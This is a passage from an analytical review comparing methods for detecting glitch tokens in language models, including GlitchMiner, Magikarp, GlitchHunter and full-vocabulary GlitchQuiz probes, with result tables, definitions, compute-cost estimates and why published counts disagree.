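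To test their premise, Wu and colleagues compared the average entropy of glitch tokens and normal tokens in ten models. The average was clearly higher for glitch tokens in every model. This supports using entropy as a guide, but a model could still be confidently wrong about a sizeable group of glitch tokens, because a few hundred others with very high entropy could raise the average by themselves.

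GlitchMiner can still find a token that the model gets confidently wrong. It tests all eight tokens in a batch whatever their actual entropy, so it flags such a token if the estimate happened to be high. The 24 neighbours it passes over remain available for later steps, and a search that tested the whole vocabulary would find every glitch token that the test can detect. The premise that glitch tokens make the model uncertain therefore affects how early the program finds a token, which matters because the search is meant to stop early.

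The entropy formula doesn't depend on the correct answer, so GlitchMiner can use the same gradient for all the neighbours. Searching directly for tokens with a low probability of correct repetition would be harder with a single gradient, because the correct answer changes with every token.

### Three templates instead of one

GlitchMiner's test for a glitch token is separate from its search. The three repetition templates are the one from the search and two that Wu and colleagues adapted from Land and Bartolo and from Li and colleagues. The failure rate of token t is

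fail(t) = (number of templates for which the most probable next token is not t) / 3.

A token counts as a glitch token only if its failure rate is 1. A token that fails under two templates and passes under the third has a rate of 2/3, so it counts as normal.

Requiring repeated failure improves precision but lowers recall somewhat. The rule excludes tokens that fail only because of an awkward prompt, but it also excludes tokens that usually fail and happen to pass once, which could still cause trouble for users.

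The rule is looser than Magikarp's in another respect. A token fails whenever the model gives a different token a higher probability, even if the failing token's probability is far above Magikarp's 1% limit.

The three templates can't correct an error that they all share. Each checks only the next token, although a model can often write the same string in several smaller tokens. If Llama-2 wrote "Mediabestanden" as "Media" followed by other pieces, a reader would see a perfect repetition, but the program would record a failure. It would record the same failure under all three templates if the model split the string each time. Generating the whole reply and comparing the strings would avoid this problem but require more forward passes.

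Adjacent characters can also cause errors, because a tokenizer can merge a quotation mark with a punctuation token that follows it. In 2024 Wu and colleagues guarded against this by placing the token between the marks « and ». The search template printed in the 2026 paper uses only ordinary quotation marks. The model may therefore sometimes receive a different token from the one being tested, unless the program inserts tokens by number rather than as text.

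### Results on ten models

Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with Magikarp and GlitchHunter on ten chat models from five families. Each detector could put forward 2,000 tokens, and the three-template test determined how many of these were glitch tokens. The table gives the number found among the first 1,000 and the first 2,000:

| Model | GlitchHunter, 2,000 | Magikarp, 1,000 | GlitchMiner, 1,000 | Magikarp, 2,000 | GlitchMiner, 2,000 |
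|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 180 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2-7B | 191 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 | 678 | 744 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45 | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44 | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 |
| Phi-3-mini | 55 | 398 | 404 | 489 | 517 |
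| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 79 | 574 | 695 | 918 | 976 |
| Average | 83.0 | 553.9 | 612.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner's average over 2,000 tokens is 10.7% higher than Magikarp's. Across all ten models, GlitchMiner found 945 more glitch tokens than Magikarp, and 747 of these came from Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The detectors performed almost equally on the two Phi models and Qwen2-7B.

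Magikarp found more glitch tokens than GlitchMiner in two cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, it found 54 more among the first 2,000 tokens tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 96 more among the first 1,000, but its count fell to 271 in the second 1,000, while GlitchMiner's rose slightly to 596. GlitchMiner's search apparently took some time to reach the part of the vocabulary where most of the failures were. Someone who could run only 1,000 tests on that model would find more glitch tokens with Magikarp's simple ranking.

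The largest relative gains were on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, where Magikarp's ranking found few glitch tokens. For Llama-2, only a tenth of its first 1,000 tokens were glitch tokens. If these models fail on many tokens they saw often in training, Magikarp can't find them because it looks for undertrained tokens, but GlitchMiner can because it uses the model's output to guide its search. The 1,000 tokens tested for Llama-2 were also well above the 640 in Magikarp's standard 2% shortlist.

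Magikarp may also have been at a disadvantage on the two Gemma-2 models. Land and Bartolo rank tokens in tied models like these by the direction of the embedding, but Wu and colleagues describe Magikarp only as a search for short embeddings. If they ranked tokens by embedding length for every model, they tested the wrong version of Magikarp on Gemma-2.

The number of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens measures precision, not the share of all glitch tokens that a detector finds. On the Qwen models, more than 90% of the tokens GlitchMiner tested were glitch tokens, so the search was probably far from finding them all. Both detectors also scored near the maximum there, so the comparison barely distinguishes them.

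#### What changed between the two versions

The 2024 version had compared the same detectors on the same ten models, with one template instead of three. Wu and colleagues gave percentages, which correspond to these average counts among the first 2,000 tokens:

| Detector | 2024, one template | 2026, three templates |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 111 | 83 |
| Magikarp | 539 | 886 |
| GlitchMiner | 849 | 980 |

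Requiring a token to fail two additional prompts cannot raise the count, so something besides the number of templates must have changed. The largest change is for Magikarp on Qwen2.5-7B, where four of its first 1,000 tokens failed in 2024 and all 1,000 failed in 2026. GlitchMiner's count for its first 1,000 tokens on that model also rose, from about 455 to 1,000.

In 2024, none of Magikarp's first 1,000 tokens for Mistral-Nemo failed, but 575 of the next 1,000 did. In 2026, 574 of the first 1,000 failed. It looks as if the first 1,000 places in the earlier ranking went to entries that did not belong there, perhaps reserved ones, and the later version removed them. The closeness of 575 and 574 could be a coincidence, since the test also changed.

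The corrections reduced GlitchMiner's lead. In 2024 its average was more than 50% above Magikarp's, although Magikarp clearly beat it on both Phi models (564 to 423 on Phi-3-mini, for example). Sander Land, who developed Magikarp, gave advice on the evaluation metrics for the 2026 paper. The 2026 results are the better guide, but the revision shows how much a baseline's score can depend on how it is run.

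### Why GlitchHunter found so few

GlitchHunter's average of 83 is hard to reconcile with the evaluation by its developers, Li and colleagues. They reported that it correctly flagged about 1,494 tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat with no false positives, while Wu and colleagues found 126 glitch tokens among 2,000 for the same model.

This is partly due to how the studies define a glitch token. Tang and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues test only repetition, so a token that the model can repeat but not spell is a false positive in Wu and colleagues' study and a correct flag in the other. Using three templates made little difference. With a single template in 2024, GlitchHunter's result for Llama-2 was 144, only 18 higher.

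The definition could explain the whole gap only if Llama-2 could repeat nearly all the tokens on GlitchHunter's list. Even if all 126 glitch tokens came from the original 1,494, the other 92% would need to pass at least one repetition prompt, which seems too many. In Qwen3.8-27B, 57% of the tokens that fail any of the three probes fail the repetition probe, although this is a much newer model and the scoring rules differ.

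The order of the tokens is another possible cause. Counting successes among the first 2,000 requires a ranked list, but GlitchHunter produces unranked clusters, and Wu and colleagues don't explain in their account of the comparison how they ordered the tokens. The order looks arbitrary, because GlitchHunter found an average of 40.9 glitch tokens in the first thousand and 42.1 in the second, whereas the other two detectors found about 40% fewer in the second thousand than in the first.

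An arbitrary order can't be the full explanation either, because shuffling a list made up almost entirely of glitch tokens leaves the yield high. The 2,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues tested must have been mostly normal by their standard. For Llama-2, those tokens can't all have come from a list like the published one, which had fewer than 2,000 entries.

This could have happened in at least two ways. The count may have included the tokens GlitchHunter samples during its search. The first round tests a random 5% of each cluster, about 12,800 tokens for Gemma-2-2B, so the first 2,000 would all be random picks. Or the program may have followed the rule as Li and colleagues printed it, which keeps every cluster and returns the entire vocabulary. In both cases, clustering would have contributed nothing to the score, which would reflect how common glitch tokens are in the vocabulary.

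A random baseline would help to settle this, but neither version of the comparison has one. For Llama-2, the repetition prompt of Fan and colleagues is a rough substitute. The model failed it for about 15% of the tokens, so 2,000 random tokens would include about 300 failures, twice as many as GlitchHunter found with one template in 2024. The prompts differ, but a detector that does no better than chance was probably not running as its developers intended, so the figure of 83 is weak evidence against clustering itself.

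## Tests of every token in ten models in 2026

GlitchMiner and earlier detectors search for glitch tokens without probing the whole vocabulary. In 2026, Tang and colleagues used their GlitchQuiz probes to test every token of ten open models. Testing every token takes more computation than testing a shortlist, but it leaves no token out, so the result depends only on the probes and the scoring rules.

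### From GlitchQuiz to a full-vocabulary test

Tang and colleagues presented GlitchQuiz at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. It is a red-teaming framework, a set of tests designed to provoke failures, and its design borrows from how people acquire language. It keeps the three tasks of Li and colleagues and adds variants of the prompts so that the results depend less on a single wording. They also report that glitch tokens can lead models to give unsafe answers.

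According to Tang and colleagues, GlitchQuiz detects glitch tokens more comprehensively than earlier methods. It tends to produce long lists because it flags any token that fails even one task, so extra tasks can only add tokens.

In October the same group published GlitchPatch, a method for repairing glitch tokens. To find the tokens that needed repair, Tang and colleagues ran the three probes on every vocabulary entry of ten models, about 5.5 million prompts in total. One of the tokens they flagged in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure". The table shows how the scoring works for this token, with invented examples of replies that would fail:

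| Probe | Correct reply | Failing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | rastructure | infrastructure |
| Spelling | r-a-s-t-r-u-c-t-u-r-e | r-a-s-t-u-c-t-u-r-e |
| Length | 11 | 14 |

Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, so a second run should give the same labels, though changing the wording of the prompt might change them.

For the repair work, the group gave each flagged token twelve other prompts, four per task, which provide some evidence on the effect of prompt wording. In some, the model had to pick the string out of a list, name one of its characters, or decide whether its length fell within a given range. Of the 27,978 flagged tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that can also be written as a series of unflagged tokens, only about 30 failed all twelve. Several of the prompts are easy to pass by guessing, so passing one doesn't show that a token works normally,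 but the results do mean that the model can do something correctly with almost all of these tokens.

#### Failures that the protocol itself may cause

The flagged and normal tokens add up to the full vocabulary for every model, so Tang and colleagues excluded no tokens. The 2026 counts therefore include the special, unreachable and partial UTF-8 tokens that Magikarp and GlitchMiner filter out, and some of these probably failed only because the probes don't suit them.

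Partial UTF-8 tokens are scored by a separate rule. If part of the token can be decoded, the probes use that part. Otherwise, the model has to list and count the bytes, even though the printed instruction asks for characters. For example, if a token holds two of the three bytes of a Chinese character, a model that counts it as one unreadable symbol and answers "1" fails, because the expected answer is 2. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the flagged tokens are single bytes or other short units that can't be assembled from unflagged tokens, which limits how much this rule can have added to the list.

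Replies also stop after 64 tokens. Few vocabulary entries are long enough for this to matter, but spelling out a 40-character string with a hyphen between each character can exceed the limit, and the model then fails even if it could have spelled the whole token correctly.

### How the count depends on the definition

Tang and colleagues flagged between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary. They then counted the tokens again under two narrower definitions, one based on repetition alone and one on repetition and spelling:

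| Model | Fail repetition | Fail repetition or spelling | Fail any probe | Share of vocabulary | Fail only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 | 17.17% | 5,447 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 | 12.38% | 2,390 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 | 13.75% | 6,485 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 35,152 | 48,287 | 18.42% | 13,135 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 | 11.86% | 5,745 |
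| Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 | 24,565 | 31,040 | 12.50% | 6,475 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 | 27,144 | 35,261 | 14.20% | 8,117 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 | 19.50% | 1,840 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 | 17,026 | 20,444 | 13.20% | 3,418 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 | 15,984 | 20,426 | 15.80% | 4,442 |

Llama-3.1-8B fails to repeat 9.1% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The spelling probe adds 4,846 tokens that the model can repeat, which brings the share to 12.9%. The length probe adds another 5,447, making the list nearly twice as long as with repetition alone. Across all ten models, the narrowest definition removes 45% of the flagged tokens.

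This analysis tested whether the choice of definition affected the comparison of repair methods. It didn't, as GlitchPatch and its three competitors ranked in the same order under each definition.

Tang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to vocabulary size, the coverage of the training text and how developers trained the tokenizer. Yet models with the same vocabulary also differ widely. Gemma-4-E4B has 12,242 more flagged tokens than the larger Gemma-4-31B, and Llama-3.1-8B has 6,148 more than Llama-3.1-70B. In each pair, the share of tokens flagged differs by nearly five percentage points, while the highest and lowest shares among all ten models differ by less than eight.

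In each pair, about half of the smaller model's extra failures are tokens that fail only the length probe (6,650 of 12,242 for Gemma and 3,057 of 6,148 for Llama). Repetition accounts for only 1,724 and 1,684, respectively. A total based on all three probes therefore partly measures how well a model counts characters.

### What a wrong length indicates

Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length probe are "largely token-specific", even though language models often miscount characters in ordinary words. At least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the probe, which suggests to them that a general weakness in counting doesn't fully explain the failures.

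The pass rate can't establish that. A model might count correctly up to ten characters and get every longer string wrong. If 85% of its vocabulary has ten characters or fewer, 85% will pass, although the failing tokens have only their length in common. A poor method of counting can also give correct answers for particular words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models, asked how often a letter occurs in a word, mostly gave one fixed answer, typically 1, which is correct for every word that contains the letter once.

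#### Long strings

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models had to count how often a letter appeared, count the different characters, or find the first or last position of a letter. Accuracy tended to fall as the strings got longer, in every model and every task.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models, including the two sizes of Llama-3.1 that Tang and colleagues used. For each of 10,000 randomly chosen words, the models had to report how often every letter occurred, and one wrong number made the whole answer wrong. The correlation between errors and word length was 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-70B, while the correlation between errors and word frequency was −0.04 for both.

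Neither study asked for the total length of a string. Fu and colleagues' task gets harder with each additional letter, and especially with repeated letters, which matter less when a model only has to count characters. Most of the words they used probably also consisted of several tokens.

#### Rare tokens

Length alone doesn't explain the 2026 failures, however. Tang and colleagues checked four common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that, on average, only 1.9% of the questions contained a flagged token. If the models miscounted long words in general, the lists would include words like "temperature" and "information", and far more questions would contain a flagged token.

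The figure also distinguishes these lists from those of Li and colleagues, whose flagged tokens made up 2% to 3% of the tokens in chat datasets. At that rate, a 100-token question would contain two or three flagged tokens. The texts differ, but the 2026 lists evidently contain few common words, even though they cover more of the vocabulary.

Most length failures therefore seem to involve uncommon tokens. This fits a result in *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), where a program recovered more of the spelling of frequent tokens than of rare ones from their embeddings in RoBERTa-Large. A model may learn less about the letters of a token that rarely appears in its training data, with no sharp boundary between normal tokens and glitch tokens.

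Rare tokens also tend to be long, which makes the effects of rarity and length hard to separate. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) addresses this in an experiment on embeddings by comparing only groups of tokens with matching lengths.

A comparison like the one in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* would also help. If flagged tokens failed the length probe much more often than other tokens of the same length and frequency, that would be good evidence that the tokens themselves are faulty.

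#### The same string as different tokens

The repair results support Tang and colleagues' argument better than the pass rate does. GlitchPatch gives the model the same text split into different tokens. The published repair rates imply that about 89% of the tokens that had failed only the length probe passed all three probes after repair. The length of the strings had not changed, so the original failures must have depended on how the tokenizer divided the text.

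This still doesn't show that the tokens are abnormal. GlitchPatch tries up to eight ways of splitting each string and keeps the best, which gives the model several chances to count correctly. Splitting might also help with any long token, since Uzan and Pinter found that models are worse at locating a letter inside a longer token. A length failure on its own is reasonable evidence that the model has learned little about a token's characters, but weak evidence that the token will cause problems in other tasks.

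### Whether flagged tokens cause failures in other tasks

Tang and colleagues also tested flagged tokens in tasks closer to ordinary use. They drew 2,000 at random from the lists of each of five models and used every token in three tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% |
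| Copying | Copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly | 39.5% |
| Code completion | Complete a function that uses the string as a name | 52.6% |

Another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answers to the questions were relevant, and agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 50. On average, 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. The figure ranged from 67.4% in Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% in Gemma-4-E4B.

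The failures were concentrated in the same tokens. If results on the three tasks were independent, about 9% of tokens would pass all three, but 29.3% did. Tokens that caused any failure caused 2.3 on average. However, some strings may be awkward in every task. It is unclear what question one could ask about something named after a punctuation mark, or how such a string could be a function name.

#### The missing control group

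Tang and colleagues report no results for normal tokens in these three tasks, so nobody can tell how many of the failures would have happened anyway. Suppose that a share b of tokens would fail for reasons unrelated to any glitch, and that these failures are independent of those caused by glitches. The share x that fails because of the token itself is then

x = 1 − 0.293 / (1 − b).

If b is 20%, x is 63%. If b is 50%, x falls to 41%.

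In a separate experiment with three models, the group placed 500 flagged tokens in sentences and asked about the ordinary words around them. Without any repair, the models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly, so a glitch token doesn't usually prevent a model from understanding the rest of a sentence. This result can't serve as a baseline for the main test, because the questions were different and every sentence still contained a flagged token.

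The repaired versions of the three tasks come closer to a control, because they use the same text with different tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so at least two fifths of the original failures were due to the tokens rather than the difficulty of the task. Almost a third of the attempts still failed. GlitchPatch had no replacement for between 10% and 22% of the sampled tokens, which accounts for some of these failures but not all of them.

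#### Repetition alone and in a sentence

The copying task is similar to the repetition probe, so the two should give similar results. The table compares the share of each model's flagged tokens that failed the probe with the share of the sample that failed in a sentence:

| Model | Failed the repetition probe | Failed to copy the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3% | 54.8% |
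| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.6% | 66.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.7% | 57.4% |

In Gemma-4-E4B, at least 18% of the flagged tokens passed the probe but failed in a sentence. The smaller models may make more mistakes elsewhere in the sentence, and a test with normal tokens would have shown whether they do. In Llama-3.1-70B, at least 8% failed the probe but passed in a sentence. The surrounding words may help the model recognise the string, or the wording of the probe may have caused the failure.

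#### The remaining 29.3%

If a token counts as a glitch token only when it causes a failure in one of these three tasks, the remaining 29.3% are false positives, and the full-vocabulary test has a precision of 70.7%. For Llama-3.1-70B, this would mean that about 5,200 of its 15,878 flagged tokens are false positives. Recall is unknown because some of the tokens that passed all three probes might cause failures in these tasks.

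Many of the false positives could be tokens that failed only the length probe, since none of the tasks requires counting characters. Such tokens make up 21.6% of the flagged tokens in the five models on average, enough to account for almost three quarters of the 29.3% false-positive rate. But Tang and colleagues don't break the results down by probe, and the differences between models don't clearly fit this explanation. Gemma-4-E4B has a much larger share of length-only failures than Llama-3.1-70B, yet more of its tokens caused trouble.

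Passing three tasks also does not prove that a token is harmless. Each token appeared in only one prompt per task, and a user might ask for something else, such as a translation or a database search.

Conversely, a token that fails a task built around it may make no difference in ordinary text. The benchmark results allow a comparison between all questions and those that contained a flagged token for which GlitchPatch had a replacement:

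| Benchmark | Subject | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, questions with such a token | Number of such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 57.2% | 57.9% | 221 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 81.3% | 75.4% | 118 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 84.7% | 73.5% | 49 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 60.1% | 69.3% | 101 |

When a flagged token was present, the models did worse on two benchmarks and better on the other two. Replacing the tokens changed the outcome in only seven of the 489 cases, five times from wrong to right and twice from right to wrong.

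## Costs and results of the detectors compared

Every detector except the full-vocabulary test reduces coverage to run the model less often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute each test takes and how many glitch tokens the detector misses.

### A formula for the cost

A rough measure of cost is the amount of text the model has to process:

cost = N × m × (p + g) + S.

N is the number of tokens tested, m the number of prompts per token, p the length of a prompt and g the length of a reply, both in tokens. S is any extra work, such as building GlitchHunter's graph, calculating GlitchMiner's gradients or training GlitchProber's classifier. Generating a reply takes longer than processing a prompt of the same length, because every reply token after the first needs another forward pass.

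Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so three probes per token make 744,960 prompts. Tang and colleagues stopped each reply after 64 tokens, so the model would generate at most 47.7 million tokens. The actual total is probably much lower, because a correct answer to the length probe is just a number. Zhang and colleagues give an average of 20 tokens per reply for their full test, and at that length the total would be 14.9 million.

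The table compares this test with tests that need less compute for the same vocabulary. The one-token test, from GlitchMiner, checks only whether the right token is the most probable next token. For each of Magikarp's prompts, the model generates three tokens.

| Test | Tokens tested | Prompts | Generated tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, 64-token replies | 248,320 | 744,960 | 47,677,440 |
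| 2% shortlist, 64-token replies | 4,966 | 14,898 | 953,472 |
| All tokens, one-token test | 248,320 | 744,960 | 744,960 |
| 2% shortlist, Magikarp's prompts | 4,966 | 14,898 | 44,694 |

Testing only a 2% shortlist of the vocabulary reduces the number of tokens to test by a factor of 50, and generating one token per reply instead of 64 reduces the generated text by a factor of 64. Testing the whole vocabulary with one-token replies can therefore take less generation than testing the shortlist with 64-token replies. However, the one-token test works only for repetition, and the tester has to write the beginning of the model's reply.

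Prompt length also varies. One of Magikarp's three prompts contains about twenty identical trials before the final request for the token, which makes it several times longer than a simple request. The extra computation is manageable for 5,000 candidates but would be substantial for a whole vocabulary.

The extra work S is small for GlitchMiner. Testing 2,000 tokens with three templates takes 6,000 forward passes and 250 gradient calculations. If each gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb, the search adds about an eighth to the computation for the tests. GlitchProber mainly needs extra memory. Even with compressed activations, it used between 83 and 131 gigabytes on the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

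The rule for combining prompts also affects how many prompts are needed. If a token has to fail all three templates to be flagged, the tester can stop testing it as soon as it passes one. Qwen3.8-27B fails the repetition probe for 16,884 tokens. If that many tokens failed the first template, the other two would need at most 33,768 prompts, for a total of 282,088 instead of 744,960. Flagging a token after any single failure reduces the total by only about 5%, because every token that passes still has to go through all three prompts.

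### What each method needs and produces

| Method | Access needed | What it measures | Tokens probed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand search of 2023 | Embeddings of related models, replies | Distance from cluster centres, then repetition | All 50,257 once, then a few thousand again | Two lists sorted by people |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings, replies | Repetition, spelling and length | 5% of each cluster per round | Unranked list |
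| Magikarp | Embeddings, output probabilities | Length or direction of the embedding, then probability of repetition | The 2% that look least trained | Ranking and a list of confirmed tokens |
| GlitchProber | Activations, replies | Internal values, then repetition | A 10% sample and the tokens its classifier picks | Unranked list |
| GlitchMiner | Embeddings, gradients, output probabilities | Uncertainty, then repetition under three templates | As many as the tester can afford | List of the tokens found so far |
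| Full test with GlitchQuiz | Tokenizer, replies | Repetition, spelling and length | All | A label for every token |

A token's absence from the list means different things for different detectors. GlitchMiner may have tested the token and found it normal, or may never have reached it. With Magikarp, the token may have passed the prompt test or ranked too low to be a candidate. Tang and colleagues' test gives a definite result for every token, but only for the wording it used.

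### Published running times

Most of the published times cannot be compared because the hardware and models differed. Times also disagree for the same two methods on the same model. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues measured 332 minutes for a full test and 107 for GlitchHunter. Zhang and colleagues, using a workstation with two A100 graphics processors, measured 620 and 74. A difference in hardware alone would have changed both times in the same direction, so the programs or their settings must have differed too.

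Even within one study, running time isn't always proportional to the amount of text processed. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, GlitchHunter processed 33% as much text as the full test by Li and colleagues but took 17% of the time. Li and colleagues write that testing a vocabulary typically takes more than a week, although their measured times range from four to eleven hours. The longer figure may include repeated runs, since testing eight models five times at six hours each would take ten days.

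Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing detectors after a fixed number of tested tokens. This makes the comparison fairer across different machines, but it leaves out the extra work S and counts a long prompt the same as a short one.

Ordinary probing takes up a large share of GlitchProber's running time. The final check took 25 minutes, apparently on Llama-2-7B-chat, where the whole program took 62 minutes. A faster classifier would therefore shorten the run only if it also sent fewer normal tokens to the final check.

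### Whether a shortlist is still worthwhile

Tang and colleagues published no times for their full-vocabulary tests, but their times for building repairs allow an estimate. For Qwen3.8-27B, they began the build by giving each of the 29,451 flagged tokens twelve prompts (353,412 in total), with the same limit of 64 tokens per reply. The whole build, including the search for replacements, took 1.02 hours on eight A100 processors. If each detection probe takes about as long as one of these prompts, all 744,960 probes would take at most 2.2 hours.

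Most of this speed probably comes from processing many prompts at once. Tang and colleagues also timed single requests, and Qwen3.8-27B took 2.75 seconds on two A100s to process a 512-token prompt and generate 128 tokens. At half that time per probe, the full set of probes would take twelve days, or three days with four copies of the model on eight A100s.

The same calculation for Mistral-7B gives at most 28 minutes on eight processors, or 3.7 processor-hours for 96,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues needed 651 minutes to run three tasks on a slightly older version with the same vocabulary size. That is 10.9 processor-hours if they used only one of their two A100s and 21.7 if they used both. The processor time for a full test fell at least about threefold on the same type of processor.

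Anyone who can run a model of this size can spare the few hours of computing needed for a complete list. A shortlist also saves less time when many tokens fail, because it has to include all of them.

Shortlists are still useful when tests are frequent or need a lot of computation. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for under-trained tokens after small trial runs, before the main training begins. Ranking the embeddings takes almost no computation, so developers can repeat it as often as they like. A ranking also helps if each token needs a long test, such as a dozen templates or a task with a long answer. A tester could also make the shortlist by running one short probe on the whole vocabulary and keeping the tokens that fail. This would catch tokens that the model handles badly even though their embeddings look normal.

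### Four counts for Llama-2-7B

Four studies tested Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and their counts range from 20 to 6,425:

| Study | Version | Tokens tested | A token counts if | Count | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Base | 639 | Its probability stays below 1% in all of nine predictions | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Chat | 2,000 | It is not the most probable next token under any of three templates | 532 | 1.7% |
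| Li and colleagues | Chat | 32,000 | The model fails at least one of three tasks | about 2,300 | 7.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat | 32,000 | The model fails one repetition prompt | 6,425 | 20.1% |

The base version is the model before its developers trained it to follow instructions. The total for Li and colleagues is calculated from GlitchHunter's recall. Their random baseline, with 898 correct flags and a recall of 39.07%, gives the same total.

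#### Shortlist or full test

Magikarp could have confirmed at most its 639 candidates, a tenth of what Zhang and colleagues found. Its shortlist would also have missed most of the tokens that fail Wu and colleagues' test. They ranked the chat model's tokens by embedding length, as Magikarp does, and only 100 of the first 1,000 failed their three templates. A shortlist of 639 would therefore have contained at most 100 of these failures. GlitchMiner found 532 by the same test, so the shortlist's recall would have been below 19%, compared with the 92% that Land and Bartolo measured on OLMo with their own rule.

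The figure of 532 is a minimum, because GlitchMiner had tested only a sixteenth of the vocabulary and was still finding glitch tokens when it stopped.

#### Model version and scoring rule

Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens on their shortlist, and the comparison above allows up to 100 in a similar set. If the base and chat models rank their tokens in about the same order, then switching from the base to the chat model, from the 1% threshold to the most probable token, and to different templates can together explain at most a fivefold difference among the least trained tokens.

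None of the four studies reports the same test on both versions, so it isn't possible to separate these effects. The threshold must account for some of the difference, because Magikarp counts a token as normal if its probability reaches 1% in any of nine predictions, three for each prompt, while GlitchMiner requires it to be the most likely token in one of three predictions.

The model version probably matters too. Land and Bartolo wrote prompts that a base model only has to continue, while the other studies mostly use requests. A chat model can misunderstand a request in ways that have little to do with the token. In Li and colleagues' repetition task, 27% of Llama-2-7B-chat's failures were cases where it repeated the question or asked for clarification.

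#### Number and wording of templates

Flagging a token only if it fails every prompt produces a much shorter list than flagging it after any failure. If a token has an independent 30% chance of failing each of three prompts, it has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of failing all three and a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of failing at least one. Real prompts resemble each other, so their results are correlated and the gap is smaller.

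Prompt wording can affect the number of flagged tokens more than the number of tasks does. Li and colleagues, whose prompts included solved examples, flagged about 4,100 fewer tokens than Zhang and colleagues, even though they flagged a token if it failed any of three tasks instead of just one. At least 64% of the tokens that failed Zhang and colleagues' single repetition prompt must have passed all three of Li and colleagues' tasks.

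The four lists also need not contain one another, because some tests check the written reply and others only the next token. Land and Bartolo's paper shares the example "Mediabestanden" with Wu and colleagues' paper, and "oreferrer" with Li and colleagues' paper, but these few examples don't show how much the complete lists overlap.

The number of tokens that one detector finds varies just as much from paper to paper. GlitchHunter correctly flagged 1,955 tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat when Zhang and colleagues ran it, about 1,494 when Li and colleagues did, and 126 when Wu and colleagues did.

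### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

The counts for the next generation's 8B models differ by a factor of 40 rather than 320. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens but are different releases.

| Study | Model | Tokens tested | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3, base | 2,540 | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, chat | 2,000 | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues, repetition only | Llama 3.1, chat | 128,256 | 11,733 |
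| Tang and colleagues, any of three probes | Llama 3.1, chat | 128,256 | 22,026 |

Embedding length predicts glitch tokens better here than in Llama-2. Land and Bartolo confirmed 22% of their candidates, compared with 3% for Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues applied their test to the 2,000 tokens with the shortest embeddings in Llama 3.1, and 935 failed. That is at least 68% more than Land and Bartolo confirmed in a longer shortlist, so the scoring rule and the model version again affect the count.

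The largest difference in the table comes from testing the whole vocabulary. Even if all 2,540 candidates had failed the repetition probe, they would have made up only 22% of the 11,733 failures. An unknown part of the difference is due to unreachable and partial UTF-8 tokens, which only Tang and colleagues kept.

### What a count means without its test

A count on its own doesn't even show which of two models has more glitch tokens. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have vocabularies of about the same size, and all four studies of Llama-2-7B also tested a version of Mistral-7B:

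| Study | Version | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Base | 53 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chat | 302 | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Chat | about 1,015 | about 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat | about 2,780 | 6,425 |

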